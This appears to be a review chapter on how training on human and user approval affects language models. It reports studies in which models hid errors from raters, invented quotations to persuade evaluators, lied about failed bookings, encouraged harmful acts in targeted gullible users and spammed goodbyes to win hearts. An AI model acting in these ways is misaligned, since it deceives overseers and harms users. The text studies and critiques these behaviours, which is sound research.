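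If the problem lies in the reward model, developers may be able to fix it there without asking people for new ratings. Leng and colleagues tried two such fixes for stated confidence.

Their first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on existing comparisons, using a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of every answer. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence copy higher if people preferred the answer, and the low-confidence copy higher if they rejected it. This needs no answer key, but if raters chose a wrong answer because it sounded good, the reward model learns to score the high-confidence copy of that wrong answer higher.

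The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of past scores, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points if the answer scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points if it scores one point below. Because the formula is linear, a model always maximizes its expected score by stating a confidence of 0 or 1, even when its answer is only slightly more likely than not to score above average.

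Leng and colleagues tested both methods on two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows some of Llama's results when it answered without working through the problem first. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA: calibration error | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
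| CommonsenseQA: accuracy | 71.8% | 76.4% | 77.5% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA: calibration error | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| TruthfulQA: accuracy | 41.1% | 46.5% | 44.1% | 47.0% | 44.6% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but in their tests of Llama, calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons, which covered six datasets and two styles of prompt. One reason is that accuracy rose, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model stays just as confident. Ordinary training also never prompted the model for a confidence score, so the reward model had no such scores to favour.

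The more informative run added a request for a confidence score to some of the training prompts and kept the original reward model. Llama's calibration error ended up higher than before RLHF in nine of the 12 comparisons. PPO-M used the same prompts with the corrected reward model, and its error was 10 to 15 points lower on the two datasets in the table. Since only the reward model differed, this is good evidence that a reward model's bias can make a language model overconfident, at least in the confidence scores it states on request.

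The corrections did not noticeably harm the models' performance in open-ended conversation. A version of PPO-M for direct preference optimization also worked well on some datasets, reducing Mistral's calibration error on TruthfulQA from 29 points to 10.

But lower average confidence does not necessarily help users decide which answers to check. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 65% of the time after ordinary RLHF, compared with 61% with PPO-M and 59% with PPO-C. When Llama answered school mathematics problems without showing its working, it got only about 10% right, and its calibration error was still 80 points even with PPO-C.

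Fein and colleagues correct the reward model without retraining it. Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The team separately averages the points for hedged answers and for plain answers with the same content. The direction from one average to the other roughly corresponds to hedging. They then remove each answer's component along that direction so that it no longer affects the score.

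They used the same technique on stated confidence, attaching the labels "low", "medium" or "high" to correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns of the table show the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the model had identified the correct answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | After correction | Confidence correlation | After correction |
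|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

For hedges, the correction almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, and the reward models still treated some hedges differently from others. On MMLU, the corrected Skywork Llama model scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version 65% of the time when it could answer the question and 34% when it could not. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

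With confidence labels, the correction doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen model but removed most of it for both Llama models, whose scores had already somewhat linked confidence to correctness. Removing only half of the component avoided this loss. A developer would therefore have to tune the correction for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

It is also unclear how much a language model would gain from the corrected rewards. Fein and colleagues did not train one with them, so nobody knows whether it would hedge in the right places or learn some other way to sound certain. Their questions also all had definite answers, unlike questions about career advice, for example.

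The preference for agreement was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on questions they could answer correctly on their own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models still favoured agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement made them less likely to favour users who were wrong, but also users who were right.

Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making the model more sycophantic, but they have not trained a model with it. The penalty would need a reliable detector of agreement, and a reply can agree with someone just by leaving out the facts against them. A model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

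## Does training on approval make models convincing rather than correct?

Dropping a hedge changes the tone of a model's answer but not its content. Training on approval might also teach a model to make its mistakes harder to notice, which is worse. The model could then give the traveller a wrong connection time and back it with an invented quotation from the airport's website. Training would push a model this way whenever hiding a mistake gets more approval than admitting it or getting the answer right.

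### When raters see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically when training on approval makes models convincing rather than correct. People often rate work they have not fully seen. ChatGPT users, for example, click thumbs up or down on answers based on web pages they never opened. In the paper's model, a rater sees part of what an AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better on average given that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so the AI learns to maximize how good its behaviour looks.

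The paper's main example is an AI agent that has installed a graphics driver and may now try to install a second package, CUDA. The rater reads only the log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log shows an error message unless the agent has added a short command that discards error messages. The log then looks the same as if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

Suppose that the rater values not trying at 0 points, a visible failure at −5, and a hidden failure at −6, because she also minds the concealment. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, she values the silent log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. By hiding a failure, the agent raises its rating from −5 to −0.6, even though the true outcome is a point worse. If r is the extra penalty for concealment, hiding errors wins whenever her suspicion is below

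5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, RLHF would teach the agent to leave its errors visible only if she were more than 83% sure that a silent log hid a failure. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors in this way deceptive inflation. They define it as any behaviour that earns a better rating while making the rater overestimate the results more, whether or not the AI intends this.

Suspicious raters create a different problem. In another example, the agent's job is to install NumPy, a Python package, and the log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. The agent can request a detailed log as proof, but the user doesn't want to read one. If the rater assumes that an empty log means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce the detailed log anyway. The paper's term for this is overjustification, which means making good work more visible even though this makes the result worse. If the rater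 instead assumes that an empty log means success, the agent learns to skip the installation, because a failed attempt would show up in the log. In both cases, RLHF fails to produce the best behaviour, which is to install the package without the detailed log.

Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general, provided that what the rater sees depends only on what happened and not on chance. If the best-rated behaviour is not truly the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The main step in the proof is a simple identity:

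how good behaviour looks − how good it is = average overestimate − average underestimate

The best-rated behaviour looks better than the truly best behaviour but produces worse results. Switching to it therefore widens the gap between how good the work looks and how good it is, which can happen only if the rater overestimates the work more or underestimates it less.

The theorem does not show how often this happens or how much harm it does. The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the AI tended to behave and reasoned perfectly about it, because she could then allow for hidden failures. In small simulations, the researchers gave the training procedure an exact description of a simulated rater's beliefs, which nobody has for a real rater, and it found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had not.

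### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for the effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare what evaluators approved with what was correct.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One answer was right, according to several readers with no time limit, and the other was the wrong answer that had attracted the most votes. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run the program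 on a given input and check the output.

The team used three reward signals:

- **Reading, task-specific:** a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages, which came from an earlier study.
- **Reading, general:** a reward model trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt and choose between two models' replies.
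- **Programming:** a reward for passing the two easiest unit tests for the problem.

The team designed the programming reward to imitate human checking, though it involved no ratings. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with evaluators' judgements (0.59) almost as closely as evaluators' judgements correlated with each other (0.63). The full set of tests correlated less closely (0.49).

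The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. Each model first learned to imitate good examples and then went through reinforcement learning. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

For the reading task, the team hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had the full passage and three minutes for each question. For the programming task, the team hired ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. All the evaluators had passed a trial round, in which the team rejected ten other candidates per task for poor accuracy, carelessness or cheating. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements. The team counted an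 output as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

The table shows what changed after reinforcement learning. Evaluation error is the share of all judgements that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
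|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Correctness | little or no gain | little or no gain | little or no gain |
| Evaluation error | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Their error rate rose much more than their approval rate. If correctness barely changed, they must have rejected more right answers as well as approved more wrong ones.

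Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on outputs from after training, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced these results. The evaluators did not try less hard, either. In programming, they spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, where the study had only ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05.

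As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone. Those models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The comparison is harder to interpret on the reading task, because the control rewarded only the choice of answer. The model never learned to argue well, and its poor arguments often left evaluators unsure.

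### How the trained models won approval

On the reading task, models invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. For a question about what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals, the model argued for its answer in general terms before training. After training, it offered what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and sums of money. The evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics.

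The trained model also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could fool even an evaluator who checked them. Its arguments were more consistent too. Before training, the model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, which revealed the mistake.

On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the program from before training passed 58.3%. Evaluators could easily find the error in the earlier program because it was in a clearly separated function. The later program's nested loops and conditions were hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which it passed. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading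 past the end of a list.

"Learning to mislead" describes the effect on evaluators better than what the programming model learned. Training rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, and it got better at passing easy tests. The reward did not favour unreadable code, and the researchers did not establish why the code became harder to read. But the harder-to-read code made evaluators more dependent on the kind of test the model had learned to pass.

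Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. A developer who tests detection methods only on deliberately planted faults could therefore overestimate how well they work on faults that arise during training.

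### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the claim that the experiment's models learned to mislead people under a standard RLHF setup. They agree that optimizing for human feedback can reward misleading people, and one of them had already studied simulated users who reward manipulation. They had planned to build on the experiment but found problems in its code.

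On the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. It therefore could not check the argument against the text and could score it only on whether it sounded right. The language model received only the opening of each story, cut off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to assess whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions. It classified 88.6% of them in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as insufficient. These figures depend on GPT-4o's classifications, but it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full story.

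A model that can't work out the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better. The original model couldn't do the task even before training. With the general reward, its accuracy went from about 52% before training to about 50% afterwards, and guessing between two answers would give 50%. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Failure to improve in this setup is weak evidence about a model that could have learned to answer correctly.

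They then reran the general-reward setting with three changes. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full story, and they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also wrote new prompts to have the language model reason before choosing an answer and to show the reward model which quotations really appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

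The programming task had similar but milder problems. The training code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. Their critique therefore weakens the programming result, which had the largest rise in approval, less than it weakens the reading results.

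### The reply, and what the rerun leaves open

Wen and colleagues replied that flawed supervision was part of the design. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real raters, who can't check a long document in a few minutes. The researchers had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They also accepted that people can disagree about where to draw the line between unintended and intended deception.

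The reply is a better defence of the reward model than of the shortened stories. Many raters, like the traveller, cannot check a source, and the study's own evaluators had three minutes with a text that takes 15 minutes to read. But the chatbot she consults can usually read the airport's website. An experiment can show whether her approval favours correct or merely convincing answers only if the model can give both. With most of the shortened stories, the model could pick the correct option only by luck.

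The two sides also disagree about disclosure. Chandna and colleagues wrote that the paper never mentioned the missing information. The paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it, so readers could easily have taken the list as shorthand. The paper does not mention that the stories were shortened.

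The rerun also has weaknesses. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but went back to the shortened stories and again withheld the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the later improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so missing information cannot fully explain the original result. The older model or its prompts must also have contributed, but they did not test these separately.

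The reruns also used a strict standard for reward hacking, which required accuracy to fall. Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval rose without a matching gain in correctness. If accuracy stays near chance while arguments become more persuasive, people will still approve more wrong answers. The reruns had no human evaluators, so they cannot show whether this happened.

The same gap affects the successful run. A model that is right 72% of the time still gets 28% wrong, and training may have made those wrong answers more convincing. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model, the gain in accuracy may or may not outweigh the added difficulty of spotting errors, depending on how well she could spot them before. A fair test would give a capable model the full text, train it on ordinary ratings, and have people judge the wrong answers that remain.

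Nobody appears to have published that test with a stronger model. The result is hard to predict from the existing studies, which used models with seven or eight billion parameters. A stronger model has more opportunity to earn approval by being right, but it can probably also write a better argument when it is wrong. An experiment with an AI shopping adviser addresses the related question of whether delaying the rating helps.

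### How well raters recognise the truth

InstructGPT is the main historical counterexample, because it was more truthful than GPT-3 and made up less. Contractors who judged its summaries could see what the model had made up because they had the source text, which Wen and colleagues' reward model did not have. However, comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 can't isolate the effect of ratings, because InstructGPT also learned from the contractors' example answers.

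Raters have more trouble spotting a wrong answer when it is well written and they have no source to check. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. To get each persuasive reply, they prompted a model to agree, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

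The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that included an explanation above the falsehood. But on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 itself rated as likely to be true, it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to choose between the explained corrections and the persuasive falsehoods, with five people judging each pair. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and had no internet access, so their choices reflect how well people in that position can tell a good argument for a truth from a good argument for a falsehood.

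The falsehoods were a worst case because the team had prompted a model to write them and picked the most persuasive ones. Results on ordinary training are more mixed. In about 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public set of ratings that Anthropic collected, people were somewhat more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views, but also if it was truthful. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

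Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model also had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies agreed less often with a user's mistaken suggestion. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more sycophantic in two ways, tailoring its feedback more to what the user seemed to like and repeating users' mistakes more often. It was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training probably contributed too. The researchers point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it, and this one did not.

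In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later checked how general the preference for agreement is. They examined hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer set of ratings from five countries. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply supported it. In two checks, the grader matched people's labels about 92% and 93% of the time. The last column of the table covers only moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid.

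| Ratings | Who gave them | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Preferred reply was less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors with their own prompts | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, both replies were equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement is modest, and it often appears where the user is right and should be agreed with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters like flattery and so teach models to flatter. They suggest that if most users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, and the model may still learn to agree in general.

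Training could still amplify this modest preference, as it could with hedges. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. If the replies were otherwise identical, training at β = 0.1 would turn that into about 97%, though differences in accuracy could make the true effect much smaller.

The last column of the table varies far more than the overall preference does. Crowdworkers playing the part of a user only slightly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, while the annotators for Community Alignment leaned slightly against it. Chatbot Arena's visitors, who wrote their own prompts and were the most like a chatbot's ordinary users, preferred such agreement by 23 points. The datasets also contain different questions and replies, so the comparison cannot prove that having a personal stake caused the difference.

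## What does a model learn from the feedback of its own users?

Unlike paid annotators, users have a personal stake and follow no rating guidelines. Some are much easier to sway than others, and the conversation can change what they want before they rate it. A man trying to quit smoking might resent a chatbot at breakfast for offering him an excuse to smoke, then thank it for the same excuse after a bad day at work.

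A model also has more information about a user than about an annotator. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot can use the user's messages, and sometimes notes from earlier conversations, to find what works on that person. The exception is an annotator who rates her own chats, as the crowdworkers did for hh-rlhf.

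Companies still have good reasons to want this feedback, since it is free and comes from the people the product is for. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta argue that annotators trained on a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

### Four simulated services

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained open model, on feedback from simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of conversation.

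| Environment | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Encouragement | Encourage the harm, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | No mention of the error | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
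| Action-advice | The user is unsure about a risky act, such as skipping medication | A good experience after doing it | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political-questions | The question reveals the user's politics | Strong agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

A second model simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The team used another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for this, except in action-advice, where they found Llama too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They then trained the model on both groups with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each example, not a choice between two answers. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle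 repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

Before training, the model was almost always safe, though it gave some bad advice about risky acts and tended strongly to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to miss a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The trained model suggested taking "a little break", and when the patient said they had skipped the dose, it replied with delight. Three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

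The booking results match Lang and colleagues' analysis of hidden errors: the lie pays until the user turns up at the restaurant.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people would rate a difficult truth above encouragement they knew was bad for them. They therefore created two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed their harmful plans, while the others preferred compassionate replies that set boundaries. The model also received a note describing each gameable user as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and each of the others as independent.

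Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm with those users while behaving well with the others. The team showed this with two versions of a restaurant worker called Mateo, one described in a note as independent and the other as gullible. Both sent the same message about shouting at his sous chef and snapping at his wife. The model praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to look for its causes, but it told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

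A simple calculation explains why the other 98% offer so little protection. Suppose a harmful reply gains *a* rating points with a gameable user and loses *b* points with anyone else, compared with a good reply. If a share *p* of users is gameable and the model cannot tell who they are, the harmful reply raises the average rating only when

p × a > (1 − p) × b

If 2% of users are gameable, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. But if the note reliably identifies gameable users, harming them raises the model's reward whenever *a* is above zero, however few they are, because the model can give everyone else the good reply.

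Follow-up experiments tested less obvious clues. In one, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to tell the groups apart by colour. In another, the team removed the notes and made the two groups' messages hard to tell apart. The model struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but could do so after a second exchange. When both groups opened with identical messages, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

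However, half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, which makes an unreliable clue much more useful. If *a* and *b* are equal, a clue is then worth acting on whenever it is more common among gameable users than among other users. If only 2% of users were gameable, it would have to be more than 49 times as common among them. The experiments therefore show targeting of a tiny minority only where the model had a clear description of each user. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously that training "can" produce such targeting and that the incentive depends partly on how easy gameable users are to identify.

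### Safety data and AI judges

The team first tried to prevent the harm by mixing conventional safety data from hh-rlhf and a second public dataset into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safety data had worked.

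The tests were poor at detecting the harmful behavior. Training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original. General test questions do not include the personal details that set off the harmful replies. To find those replies, a developer would have to examine conversations like the ones used in training, which outside evaluators usually cannot do.

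The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out highly rated conversations that it classified as harmful before the model trained on them. The researchers tried giving GPT-4o-mini a general question about harm, a set of written principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried training the model against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best and none was reliable across the four environments.

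Filtering the training data with a judge failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline replies that remained. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge missed many of the harmful replies. This happened in booking-assistance even though the judge had access to the booking errors and its instructions listed hiding them as an example of deception.

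Filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. When a user who wanted a film festival pass worried about reading subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The user never learned that the booking system had failed. This is arguably worse than the lie, because the user would have discovered the lie at the cinema.

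Carroll, in a talk called *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, compared removing one kind of manipulation at a time to whack-a-mole, since the reward for manipulation stays in place. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even in 2024, would probably catch more. An audience member asked whether a developer could identify gameable users and exclude their ratings. Carroll thought there might be a way, because the relevant traits sometimes appeared in the trained model's written reasoning, but the team had not tried it.

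Reading the model's written reasoning was not a dependable safeguard either. Before encouraging a man to take methamphetamine to get through his shifts, the model wrote that this would help him feel "worthy and hopeful". Its reasoning almost never led it to avoid a harmful reply, and usually justified the reply as good for the user. Williams and colleagues do not treat these passages as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

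### What simulated users cannot show

These experiments show what training does when some users reward harm, but not how many real users would, because the researchers wrote that behaviour into the simulation. They also set up some of the situations so that the booking tool consistently failed and risky acts turned out well for the people who tried them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show what can happen in plausible settings, not how often it does.

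The simulated users also rated every reply, whereas real users rate very few, and the users who rate replies may not be typical. Most of the training used conversations of only one or two turns. The team tried up to ten, but training became unstable, so the experiments reveal little about influence that builds up over weeks.

Testing this on vulnerable people would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people, but that study used paid evaluators, and its results on the reading task are disputed.

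### Hearts from real users

Han and colleagues trained on reactions from real users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users could add a heart to a reply, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and about one reply in 1,000 received one. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to use the chatbot in their second week. That correlation does not show that the replies people loved caused them to return.

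The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from real users. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of this reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' comparisons. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

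| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version earned 28% more hearts, or about 280 more per million replies. The moderate version's 9.7% gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many of them.

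Users gave the extra hearts mainly in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while its replies stayed about the same length. Han and colleagues say in their summary that the method maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in their tests. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model, so a 16% drop does not mean 16% more answers were wrong. The live test counted hearts and did not measure accuracy.

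The team reports that the reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their requests. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. In one example, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye in response to a series of unintelligible messages. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

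In this case, training on user approval produced a chatbot that tried to end conversations, because the reward depended on a single reaction, the heart, and not on time spent. Approval training therefore doesn't necessarily produce a chatbot that keeps people talking. Han and colleagues limited the problem by giving hearts less weight. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, but they had not tested this.

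### When a model improves, and when it decays

Meta's test compared finished models. A model that kept learning from its users every day could also compound its own mistakes. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies this problem using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful.

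Most of the experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. The table shows average scores out of 100 on shopping tasks kept out of training. The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| How the system chose what to learn from | Simulated user | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Plain | 14 | – |
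| True outcome | Realistic | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| User's explicit verdict, read without error | Plain | 42 | – |
| Model's own judgement, with the user's comments | Plain | 15 | 5 after a year |
| Separate model reading reactions, second version | Realistic | 23 | – |
| Separate model reading reactions, third version | Realistic | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

Plain users either reacted directly to what the model had bought or stayed silent. Realistic users could also be vague, or polite about failures. When the model judged its own work, it improved to about 52 in the first week and then declined, even though it could read the users' comments.

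Shoppers' politeness caused three of the five runs with the second version of the reaction reader to fail. In one run, a shopper asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave that reaction the top score, so the model trained on a failure as if it were a success. In all three runs, the model trained on such failures on the first night, and its scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

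Kongsilp designed the third version to check first whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it counted polite complaints and reactions from users who had given up as successes 1% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This was not an independent test, because the third version's instructions included an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's goodbye. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs that used the true outcome, but Kongsilp does not know whether this caused the decline.

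Across 97 of the WebShop runs, the larger the share of failures among a run's lessons, the lower its final score tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp concedes that this is partly circular, because a model that has stopped working produces little except failures. The first night is better evidence, since the models started out about equally good. Of the 20 runs that used a reaction reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of them ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

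All the users were simulated, and most conditions had only three to five runs. The shopping task was unusually fragile, because the models mainly learned to complete a purchase and hardly improved at choosing products. Learning one bad behavior might do less damage to a larger model with broader skills. The study is a preprint funded by a company that owns the rights to the work, though the data and code are public.

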